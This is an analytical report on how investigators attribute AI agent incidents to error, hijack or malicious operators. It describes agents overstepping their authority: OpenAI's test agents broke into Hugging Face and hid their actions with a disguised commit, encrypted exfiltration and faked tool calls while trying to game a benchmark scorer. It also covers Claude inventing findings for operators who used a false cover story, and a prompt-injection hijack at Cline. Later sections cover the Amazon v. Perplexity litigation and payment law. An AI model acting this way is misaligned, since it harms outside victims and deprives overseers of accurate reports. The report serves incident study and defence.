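Anthropic learned more from the range of targets. A firm might test 30 clients, but each client would know about the test. An investigator can ask the targets whether they gave permission, so permission is one of the few facts that can separate a malicious operator from an honest tester doing the same work. Over ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. It doesn't report their replies, but the outcome it describes would be unusual for an authorised test: confirmed intrusions, a search for data of intelligence value, and signs that the operators passed their access to other teams.

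Claude's reports would have misled an investigator, and they sometimes misled the operators. Claude overstated its findings and occasionally invented them. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results before using them. If someone had asked Claude what the work was for, it would presumably have repeated the cover story, since that was the only explanation it had.

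Soon after the report appeared, security researchers outside Anthropic questioned how independently Claude had worked and objected that the report gave other companies no technical details to check. The report names no victims and lists none of the internet addresses or files by which another company could recognise the group. It also doesn't explain how Anthropic connected the operators to the Chinese state.

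The doubts about independence concern Anthropic's estimate that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic infers this from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but its report doesn't define a unit of work. In one of the report's examples, Claude works for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude works for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. If the shorter times occur together and the longer times occur together, people account for about 3% to 5% of the time, well below the 10% to 20% of effort that Anthropic assigns to them. Both figures can be right, because a minute spent choosing a target may matter more than an hour of scanning, but the 80% to 90% estimate depends heavily on what Anthropic counted.

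Anthropic doesn't report how many honest customers its detection methods also flagged, which is a more serious gap for judging intent. That false-alarm rate matters beyond this one group, because the malware reference site Malpedia links 37 designations like GTG-1002 to a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026.

### Signals that matched and signals that differed

The principal's instructions distinguished GTG-1002 from the other two incidents, because its operators had asked for the intrusions, whereas PocketOS and Cline had not asked for what their agents did. The text in the GitHub issue pointed to a hijack at Cline. PocketOS reported no similar text, but only a complete log could show that there was none. Neither valid credentials nor the type of agent distinguished the three incidents.

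The table compares the three incidents, using the January session for Cline unless noted. Because there is only one incident of each kind, some differences may come from the task rather than the cause. For example, a malfunctioning agent could contact many outside organisations, and a malicious operator could attack just one.

| Signal | Error: PocketOS | Hijack: Cline | Malicious operator: GTG-1002 | Comparison |
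|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Valid Railway token | Valid access to Cline's issue system; a valid npm token in February | Working Claude accounts and, at some targets, working stolen credentials | Identical in being valid |
| Type of agent | Claude model able to run commands | Claude model able to run commands | Claude model able to run commands | Identical |
| Appearance of a single step | An ordinary deletion request | An ordinary software installation | An ordinary security-testing task | Identical in looking routine |
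| The agent's own account | A confession written afterwards, which left out the token | In Khan's test, a harmless description of a hostile command | Exaggerated and sometimes invented findings | Unreliable in all three |
| Match with the principal's request | The principal hadn't asked for the deletion | The principal hadn't asked for the installation | The operators had asked for the intrusions | Different for GTG-1002 |
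| Text from an outsider | None reported | An instruction in the issue title | None reported; the false story came from the operators | Different for Cline |
| Volume and pace | One request, nine seconds | One issue, open for five minutes | Thousands of requests at the peak, several per second | Different for GTG-1002 |
| Targets | The principal's own data | The principal's own release system, and later its users | Roughly 30 outside organisations | Different in all three |
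| Apparent gain | None for anyone | Publishing tokens for a stranger | Data and continuing access for the operators | Different in all three |

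## The Hugging Face break-in and the question of who was behind it

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They had no authorised session there and got in by using other people's exposed credentials and flaws in the company's software. The case is therefore little help in deciding how far to trust a properly opened session, but it does test whether a victim can tell a criminal's agents from a developer's malfunctioning ones. Hugging Face couldn't do this without OpenAI's internal records, which established that the agents belonged to OpenAI.

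### The break-in and the first explanation

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. On 10 July, one of the agents found credentials for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. Early the next morning, an agent uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server return private files. By that afternoon the agents could run their own commands there. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who reviewed the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents took part. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

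Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company had determined that an autonomous agent system carried out the whole attack, apparently using software built for security research. It didn't know which language model the system used, but suggested it was either a commercial model whose safeguards the attacker had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The company also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

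Hugging Face was right that the model lacked its usual safeguards, but OpenAI had switched some of them off itself to measure what its models could do. Neither of Hugging Face's suggestions covered the possibility that the attack came from a developer's own test and that nobody had ordered it. On 20 July, the Axios report *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* still presented the attack as a sign that AI was moving from assisting hackers to leading operations.

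### What Hugging Face could learn alone

Hugging Face used language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the attack, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from what it took to be decoys. Some of these supposed decoys may have been failed experiments, since hundreds of agents were trying different methods at once.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

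The best clue to the motive was what the intruder had taken. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes a later account in which Hugging Face says the intruder accessed only five datasets of customer content. Their names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, CyberGym. Someone planning to demand a ransom would probably have taken more. But a criminal might also want worked examples of how to exploit software, and so might a person trying to cheat on the benchmark.

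Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautiously mapping out what it could do, but a careful spy would behave in much the same way.

Other evidence suggested malice. One agent submitted a malicious change to a private code repository and described it as "Temporary CI network diagnostics". Another looked for connections that might pass as home internet addresses. Agents also encrypted a private archive and split it into five parts before uploading it to a public dataset. The agents were concealing their actions while trying to pass a test, though investigators often take concealment as a sign of bad intent. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents frequently reasoned about getting past automated checks and only rarely about hiding from people, but Hugging Face could not see this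 reasoning.

### Matching two companies' records

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research systems. OpenAI saw no connection with Hugging Face at first. Its staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found an account at another company where the agents had been storing files.

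On 20 July, the staff found Hugging Face credentials among those files and told Hugging Face. The two companies then compared what they had:

- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its response to the break-in.
- The name of an OpenAI server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- The outside storage account appeared there too.

OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. Any one of the three matches could have had another explanation. The agents had found some credentials in a public dataset, where another attacker could have found them too. Together, the matches are hard to dismiss as coincidence, but they don't show who was in control. A criminal who had broken into OpenAI's server and launched the attack from there could have left the same traces. The agents themselves had used another organisation's computer as a relay in this way.

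OpenAI could determine who was behind the break-in because it had transcripts of its agents' commands and written reasoning. Hugging Face could see only the effects of those commands on its systems. Even if it had recognised the server's name immediately, it would have needed OpenAI to tell it whether the commands came from a test, an employee or an intruder.

The discovery also depended partly on chance. Agents set off the alert on 19 July by attacking OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have taken longer to search its records. A victim could speed up such a search by sending developers hashes of the stolen credentials. Each developer could then check its agents' files for a match without receiving any credential it didn't already have.

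OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were involved in the break-in. Hugging Face's chief executive said that day that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He said this five weeks before OpenAI published its technical report and METR published the outside review, both on 26 August.

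### What the agents wanted

In each ExploitGym task, an agent must use one specified flaw to break into a target program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The ExploitGym paper estimates that this is unintentionally impossible for roughly 30–40% of the targets.

Within hours of setting up a shared message board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags and could calculate the answers. However, they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't included such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags. Not knowing this, they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and some hoped that other agents' test records at Hugging Face would reveal how it worked.

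Fortune describes the agents as looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues think learning about the scorer was the more important motive. Hugging Face couldn't have used its log to tell these aims apart, because an agent with either aim would download benchmark datasets and records of earlier runs.

The reviewers had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They asked a language model to identify why 100 agents had joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have several reasons.

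| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer, its code or information about it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

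At least 86 of the agents had both of the first two reasons, since 97 + 89 − 100 = 86. The model labelled the scorer as the main reason for about 60 agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. If 15 of those 60 belonged in the second group, each group would have about 45. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the labels carefully and say the two motives were often hard to separate, so they say only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer. The evidence that the agents were trying to pass the test is much stronger than the evidence for the ranking of their reasons.

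The messages and the agents' behaviour support the same view. By 10 July, before the attack became the main topic on the board, most messages were about ways to trick the scorer. One leading coordinator later asked other agents to check whether Hugging Face's network was connected to the programs they had to attack. They found no connection, and the coordinator then seemed to lose interest in the network, which a thief would have had little reason to do after just breaking into it. However, the coordinator's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have stopped running.

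The agents wrote this reasoning before they acted, which makes it better evidence than the confession of the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. The reviewers also found no evidence that the agents tried to falsify their reasoning to fool the scorer, although the agents put great effort into falsifying the record of their commands. The reasoning may still be an incomplete account of what caused their actions.

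### How reliable the review is

Wijk and colleagues couldn't read 1,300 very long transcripts in the six days they spent at OpenAI, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. It ran about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, and an unreleased research model ran the rest.

GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. For example, when it described the disguised change to Hugging Face's code, it didn't make clear that the agent had been deceptive. Such errors make the agents look more innocent, which is a serious problem when judging whether they were malicious. Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that the model misled them deliberately, though they noticed no case of it.

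The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which the recorded command or its output wasn't the real one. The examples the reviewers found were all small, obvious tests, but they acknowledge that better fakes would have been harder to find.

OpenAI's first selections of transcripts were far from complete. The reviewers discovered this when they took random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the roughly 285 transcripts it had supplied contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then ran a simple search for any agent that had used the board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the reviewers already had. The combined set covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Without the separate record of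 messages, the reviewers would have had much more difficulty measuring what was missing.

OpenAI also chose the dates the review covered and could remove non-public information from the published version. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They didn't check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

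### Ruling out an attacker

The test instructions restricted the agents to the specified flaw, so OpenAI, unlike the GTG-1002 operators, hadn't asked for a break-in. The agents identified the break-in as beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another reached the same conclusion but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Unless an attacker was steering them, this was still a malfunction.

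A hijack is harder to rule out, because many agents joined the attack after reading messages from someone else. In a single agent's transcript, an assignment from the message board could look just like prompt injection. AgentTracer might trace the attack to the board and report a hijack. To tell the two apart, an investigator has to find out who wrote the message.

When Wijk and colleagues checked the completeness of their final set, they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and most of the other seven to a likely author among the agents. They weren't looking for a human intruder, but the result makes it unlikely that one posted often. It doesn't rule out an intruder who posted a single decisive message.

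The origin of the attack is therefore more informative. On 9 July, the agent that had started the board came across a restricted CyberGym dataset on Hugging Face. It considered asking whether anyone had credentials, then posted to the board about it. Another agent took up the search and found credentials the next day. The first agent's transcript shows that it had the idea while working on an impossible task, with no sign of an outsider's instruction. Hugging Face's log couldn't have shown this, because the agent had the idea two days before the break-in and wrote it down on OpenAI's systems.

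### The Medicare portal

Attribution takes longer when the developer doesn't find the activity promptly or doesn't report it. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access and at least ten days after learning of it.

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' likely role on the day it found the evidence. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion, kept the logs and announced the attack, so the two companies could compare their findings within hours. The Medicare dates don't show whether the government had noticed the access on its own, or what the agents were trying to do.

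The victim can also lose its own evidence during a delay this long. If a portal deleted its access logs after 60 days, for example, a warning on day 84 would come too late to compare them with the developer's records. The portal's operator would have to rely on the developer's account of what its agents had done.

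## Amazon v. Perplexity and disputed agent purchases

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company, concerns an agent that shops in accounts whose owners have logged in and asked for its help, whereas OpenAI's agents had no permission to be in Hugging Face's systems. Amazon argues that Perplexity needs Amazon's permission as well as the customer's.

In August 2026 an appeals court sided with Perplexity on a preliminary question. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes the ruling as the first by a US federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. The judges considered who had entered Amazon's computers, but other laws determine who pays when an agent buys something its principal didn't want.

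### How Comet shops in a customer's account

Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the customer's own computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, the appeals court's opinion, explains how the Assistant finds a product:

1. The customer asks the Assistant to look for an item on Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from her computer to Perplexity's servers.
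3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The Assistant follows the instructions in her browser, which exchanges data with Amazon's servers.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Amazon receives requests from the customer's usual computer, in the session she opened.

Browsers send websites a user-agent string, a line of text that describes the software making the request. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would identify the Assistant and so let Amazon block it. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store, and repeated this afterwards. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon says Perplexity disguised its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. The companies disagree about whether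 Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

An accurate user-agent string would have shown Amazon only that an agent was present. Perplexity had a commercial reason not to identify its agent, since Amazon intended to block any agent that did so. When shops do this, honest agents have as much reason to hide as malicious ones.

### An injunction that never took effect

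Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. To succeed under the part of the CFAA at issue, Amazon has to show that Perplexity:

- intentionally accessed a computer
- had no authorisation, or went beyond it
- obtained information as a result
- did this to a "protected" computer, a category that includes computers used in interstate commerce
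- caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She had called it a close decision. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. As evidence of Amazon's loss, she cited the many hours its employees had spent on tools to detect and block Comet.

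Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that, under the judge's ruling, an agent might break the law even with the user's permission. A customer could open a session on her own account, but her permission alone didn't authorise Perplexity to access Amazon's computers.

The order barred Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained that way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. Chesney delayed the order for seven days so that Perplexity could go to the appeals court. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March that the appeals court had paused the order, so Comet's customers could keep using the Assistant on Amazon.

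### Who accessed Amazon's computers

On 4 August 2026, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the injunction. They concluded that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers, so they didn't need to decide whether a customer's permission was enough.

Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout without Apple entering the shop's computers. It argued that any intent behind the Assistant's actions belonged to the user who gave the instruction. Amazon replied that the Assistant acts autonomously, whereas Safari doesn't decide what to click. It said the Assistant's actions are Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers direct it.

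Neither side had a close precedent. In 2016, the same court held Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. But the judges assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and mostly discussed whether that access was authorised. In 2022, a district court refused to apply the CFAA to a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to users. Smith acknowledged that the Assistant does more than that extension, because it actively navigates the site.

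The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. Smith read "whoever" as a person or an organisation, and described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person". He found, on the evidence before the court, that Perplexity did not use that tool to enter Amazon's computers by receiving screenshots and returning instructions. The customer accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help. The California claim failed for the same reason, although that law also covers causing access and may define access more broadly.

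The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. They applied it in Amazon's civil case because the CFAA is mainly a criminal law. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon's computers, a prosecutor might accuse Perplexity's customers of helping. The judges doubted that Congress wanted to make people criminals for shopping with an AI browser.

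This reasoning is harder to apply to a hijacked agent. Suppose hidden text in a product listing makes the Assistant open a customer's order history and send it to a stranger. Her browser made the request, but she didn't intend it. It seems more accurate to say that the attacker intentionally accessed the data, using her agent as his tool. The judges weren't deciding such a case. Amazon's login records would show only the customer, so deciding one would require evidence of the hidden text and of what the Assistant did after reading it.

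### The two companies' security arguments

Amazon said it barred the Assistant to protect customers' accounts. According to Mondaq (2026), Amazon alleged in its lawsuit that Comet increased the risk to customers' data by sending private account information to Perplexity's servers. Amazon also told the appeals court that several security researchers had confirmed the dangers.

Perplexity answered that Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce the risks and that Perplexity had since dealt with them. It also questioned Amazon's motive, saying that agents don't have eyes to see the advertising Amazon shows its customers. *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers* (Yona, 2026) notes that Amazon disputes this account of its motives. But advertising does matter to Amazon, which has complained that it has to filter out AI-generated views before charging advertisers,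 according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*.

The judges found Amazon's security evidence weak. Only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. The judges were also unconvinced by the argument that the Assistant might choose a worse price or delivery option, because customers might not blame Amazon for the choices of a tool they had decided to use.

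This judgement concerned whether Amazon had shown enough harm to justify an injunction, so it isn't evidence that Comet is safe. A shop's customers could suffer from attacks like the Whispers even if the shop had never recorded one. However, those attacks come from dishonest merchants, and blocking the Assistant would protect customers only by taking it away from all of them.

### What the ruling left open

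Smith wrote that the court was not creating a new legal regime for agents. The decision covers only "access" under the two computer laws, on the facts in the record. Amazon may still set rules for its customers through its terms of service. The judges didn't consider whether Perplexity could be liable under tort law for the Assistant's actions.

A terms-of-service claim can succeed after a CFAA claim fails. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) gives the example of hiQ, which collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit ruled for hiQ on the CFAA in 2022, but a district court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

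Amazon's position is more awkward because the people using Comet on its site are its own customers. In comments added to McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves those customers. If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, Amazon might have a claim against her for using a forbidden tool, though it could more easily close her account than sue her. Amazon might also try to sue Perplexity for interfering with its contracts, one of the theories that WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) lists as still available.

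A court could also rule differently on an agent that works differently from Comet. The National Law Review suggests it might matter whether the provider's own servers contact the website, the provider controls the login credentials, the agent acts without a specific instruction, or the agent gets around a technical barrier. ChatGPT Agent and Manus ran in their providers' clouds in the FP-Agent experiment, so the ruling may not protect them as it protects Comet.

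This gives developers a legal reason to run agents on customers' computers. WSGR Data Advisor advises them to avoid connecting their own servers directly to other companies' websites. But a shop can often recognise an agent more easily when it runs in a provider's cloud, because its requests come from the provider's network. The legally safer design can therefore give the shop less evidence about who or what is using the session.

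### The case after August

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider on 18 August. It argued that the three judges had applied the wrong standard when they reviewed Chesney's decision, and that their ruling could dominate an area with little case law (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review*, 2026). A software trade group supported the request, arguing that the judges had overlooked evidence that Perplexity controlled the Assistant, and that their ruling left companies unsure when they are responsible for what their agents do (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

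Amazon then returned to the district court with an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with data from Perplexity's own servers. Amazon also blocked Meta's Muse from its store. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*).

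Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* on 1 December that the judge had since dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to continue. If the Assistant connects to Amazon differently on those devices, the August ruling might not settle who accesses Amazon's computers there. No court has reached a final decision in the case.

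### A shirt the agent wasn't supposed to buy

Whether a Comet user accessed a website is a separate question from whether she agreed to a purchase, so the ruling against Amazon doesn't mean that she must pay for everything the Assistant orders.

Suppose a customer tells her agent to find a blue linen shirt for under $60 but not to buy it. That afternoon she receives a receipt for a $48 shirt, and three companies have accurate records of what happened.

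| Company | What its record shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Order 7316 for one shirt at 14:07, from her logged-in account | Her instruction not to buy |
| Agent provider | Her instruction, the pages the agent read and any click it made | The order number and the card payment |
| Payment service | $48 to the retailer at 14:07, from her saved card | The item, the instruction and who clicked |

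The retailer's records show a valid order, and the payment service's records show a valid payment. The provider can see the instruction but may not know that a click led to a completed sale. No reference number appears in all three sets of records, so somebody has to match them by time, account and amount. The customer has the strongest reason to do this, but she probably can't see the retailer's session data or the provider's full log. Signed mandates could supply a shared reference, and a shop that required a mandate would have refused this order because she never approved a purchase.

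Matching the records would also help to find the cause. The table shows what an investigator might expect, based on how these systems work.

| Cause | Provider's log | Retailer's session data |
|---|---|---|
| The agent overlooked "don't buy" | The agent clicks "Place order" | Her browser, with the agent's pasted text and jumping pointer |
| Text in a listing told the agent to buy | The same click, after the agent read the text | The same as for an error |
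| A thief used her session cookie | No such click | Probably a different browser, and often a new delivery address |
| She bought the shirt herself and regrets it | No such click | Her browser, with a human mouse path |

The thief and the customer who changed her mind look the same in the provider's log, and the error and the hijack look the same in the retailer's data. An investigator with both records could tell all four cases apart, provided that the records were complete and the thief hadn't imitated the customer's browser.

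### Unauthorised transfers and card disputes in the United States

If she paid by debit card, Regulation E applies, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if another person initiates it without actual authority and she receives no benefit from it. But if she gave that person her card, code or other means of access, she is responsible for their transfers, even those that go beyond what she allowed, until she tells the bank that the person no longer has permission.

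The rule was written with people in mind, such as a relative who borrows a card, and its wording doesn't fit software neatly. But the customer would probably lose a dispute over an agent's error on either of the obvious readings. If the agent is her tool, she initiated the payment herself. If its provider counts as another person, she gave that person access, and telling the agent not to buy didn't notify the bank. She could argue that a program acting against her instructions is neither her tool nor another person, but a court would have to extend the rule to agree.

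The stolen session is much clearer, because the thief is another person and she gave him nothing. If she reports the theft within two business days of learning about it, she loses at most $50 and the bank has to cover the rest, whether or not anyone catches him. If she waits longer, her share can rise to $500. If she leaves a transfer on her statement unreported for more than 60 days, she may also have to bear later losses. Carelessness with her password doesn't increase her share.

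A hijack falls between these cases. The attacker had no authority to make the payment and the customer got no benefit from it, which supports treating it as unauthorised. US regulators also treat a transfer as unauthorised when a criminal tricks a consumer into revealing her login details and then uses them. But this attacker influenced an agent to which the customer had given access, without ever having her login details, and the bank could argue that the exception for access she granted covers whatever the agent did. The wording of Regulation E doesn't settle this, so the outcome could depend on whether the investigator calls the same payment a hijack or a malfunction.

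The burden of proof matters when nobody can establish the cause. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements, the bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. If the evidence points equally to the customer's agent and a thief, the bank should bear the loss. The bank normally has ten business days to investigate, but can take longer if it credits the customer's account in the meantime. The Act also prevents banks from removing these rights by contract. Account terms that treat an agent's actions as the customer's own may therefore help a bank when the agent makes an error, but they can't make a thief's transfer authorised.

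Credit cards come under a different federal rule, Regulation Z. It also limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but takes account of *apparent* authority, meaning authority that others reasonably infer from her conduct. A shop that sees an agent in her logged-in account, with access to her saved card, could say she made it look entitled to buy. Her private instruction wouldn't change what the shop saw.

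If she paid by credit card, she can also dispute a charge for goods that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. She must normally do this within 60 days of the statement, and she can withhold the disputed amount while the card issuer investigates. She may be able to use this rule without showing why the agent ordered the shirt if she refuses it when it arrives, but wearing it would badly weaken her case.

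Card networks have a dispute procedure, the chargeback, in which the customer's bank recovers money from the merchant's bank. The traditional grounds include fraud, goods that never arrived and goods that don't match their description. An agent's mistaken order fits none of these well, because the shop was honest and delivered what the agent ordered. Calling the order fraud would be inaccurate and could leave the retailer paying for a malfunction in somebody else's software.

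The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows programs to form contracts for their users even if nobody reviews the result. It may also let a person cancel a purchase she made by mistake on an automated website, if the site gave her no chance to correct the mistake and she reports it promptly and returns the goods. It isn't clear that this helps when her agent made the mistake, because the retailer probably showed a confirmation page that only the agent read.

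### The European payment rules

Under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with her bank or other payment provider. If she denies authorising it, the provider has to prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment correctly. The provider's record that she used her card or app isn't necessarily enough to prove that she authorised the payment.

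For an unauthorised payment, the provider generally has to refund the customer by the end of the next business day. It may withhold the refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them to the national authority. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss after a theft, but not if she couldn't have detected the theft before the payment. If her provider didn't require strong authentication, she bears nothing unless she acted fraudulently. If a thief steals her session, she should therefore get most or all of her money back quickly.

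Whether a customer can dispute a payment that her agent made in error depends on how the payment was approved. If she approved a €48 payment to the retailer on her phone, dynamic linking makes it difficult for her to deny that she consented, even if she thought she was approving something else. If the agent approved the payment using credentials she had given it, she could argue that she had never agreed with her bank to give consent through an agent. The bank might reply that handing over the credentials was gross negligence, which would make her liable for the whole loss. Under Regulation E, by contrast, negligence doesn't increase the customer's share of the loss.

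The same questions arise when an attacker hijacks the agent. If the customer approved the payment after the agent misled her, the payment is probably authorised and she has no general right to a refund from her bank. If the agent approved it alone, her claim is stronger, but the bank can still argue that she was grossly negligent. The outcome depends on who approved the payment and how carefully she protected her credentials, so a refund may not require anyone to find the text the attacker injected.

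Two more rules in the Directive can be applied without knowing why the agent acted as it did. If the agent enters a wrong account number, a bank that pays that account has generally executed the order correctly, though it must make reasonable efforts to help recover the money. This applies whether the agent misread the number or copied it from a forged bill. The other rule lets a payer claim a refund within eight weeks if a merchant initiated a card payment or direct debit under an authorisation that didn't state the exact amount, and the amount was more than she could reasonably have expected. She might use this rule against a merchant that exploits a vague permission given to her agent.

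European consumer law offers a simpler solution for the shirt. A customer can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so nobody has to decide whether the agent made a mistake, followed hidden text or did what she asked. The shop must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, but she usually pays to send the goods back. The right to withdraw doesn't cover some purchases, such as made-to-order goods or a hotel room for particular dates.

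### When someone has to know the cause

The table applies these rules to the three causes. It assumes that the customer reports the problem promptly and hasn't acted fraudulently.

| Rule | Agent's error | Hijacked agent | Stolen session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation E (US debit card) | Probably the customer's loss | Unsettled | The bank's loss, apart from up to $50 |
| Regulation Z (US credit card) | Probably the customer's loss, unless she can refuse the goods | Unsettled, and apparent authority may count against her | The card issuer's loss at first, apart from up to $50 |
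| EU payment rules | Depends on who approved the payment and how | Depends on the same facts, and on any gross negligence | The provider's loss, apart from up to €50 |
| EU right to withdraw | The shop refunds returned goods | The shop refunds returned goods | She made no purchase, so she relies on the payment rules |

Under both US payment rules, the customer's refund can depend on whether the loss came from a malfunction or a theft, and the bank usually can't tell which it was. The EU payment rules depend more on consent and care. The right to withdraw doesn't require anyone to tell the two apart, but it works because the shop can resell a returned shirt, and a bank can't recover a transfer from a thief in the same way.

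A prompt refund for an agent's mistake moves the loss to the shop or bank that pays it. That company may want to recover the money from the agent's provider, and to do so it usually has to show what went wrong. If the provider released a model that ignored the word "don't", the claim concerns a faulty product. If a dishonest merchant planted the text that misled the agent, the merchant is the obvious defendant, although the provider might share the blame for failing to protect its agent. The provider holds most of the evidence in both cases.

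Ropes & Gray report growing interest in laws that address agents directly. A Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), dates from July 2026. Until Congress passes a new law, courts have to apply existing rules to agents, though those rules were written for people who lend their cards and thieves who steal them.

For small purchases, the companies may sensibly decide not to look for the cause. Suppose taking back the $48 shirt costs the retailer $12 in postage and handling, while obtaining and reading the provider's log would cost $40. The retailer saves $28 by accepting the return without investigating. If the same agent buys 5,000 unwanted shirts in a week, the returns cost $60,000, and the retailer and the provider have good reason to combine their records before the next week's orders arrive.
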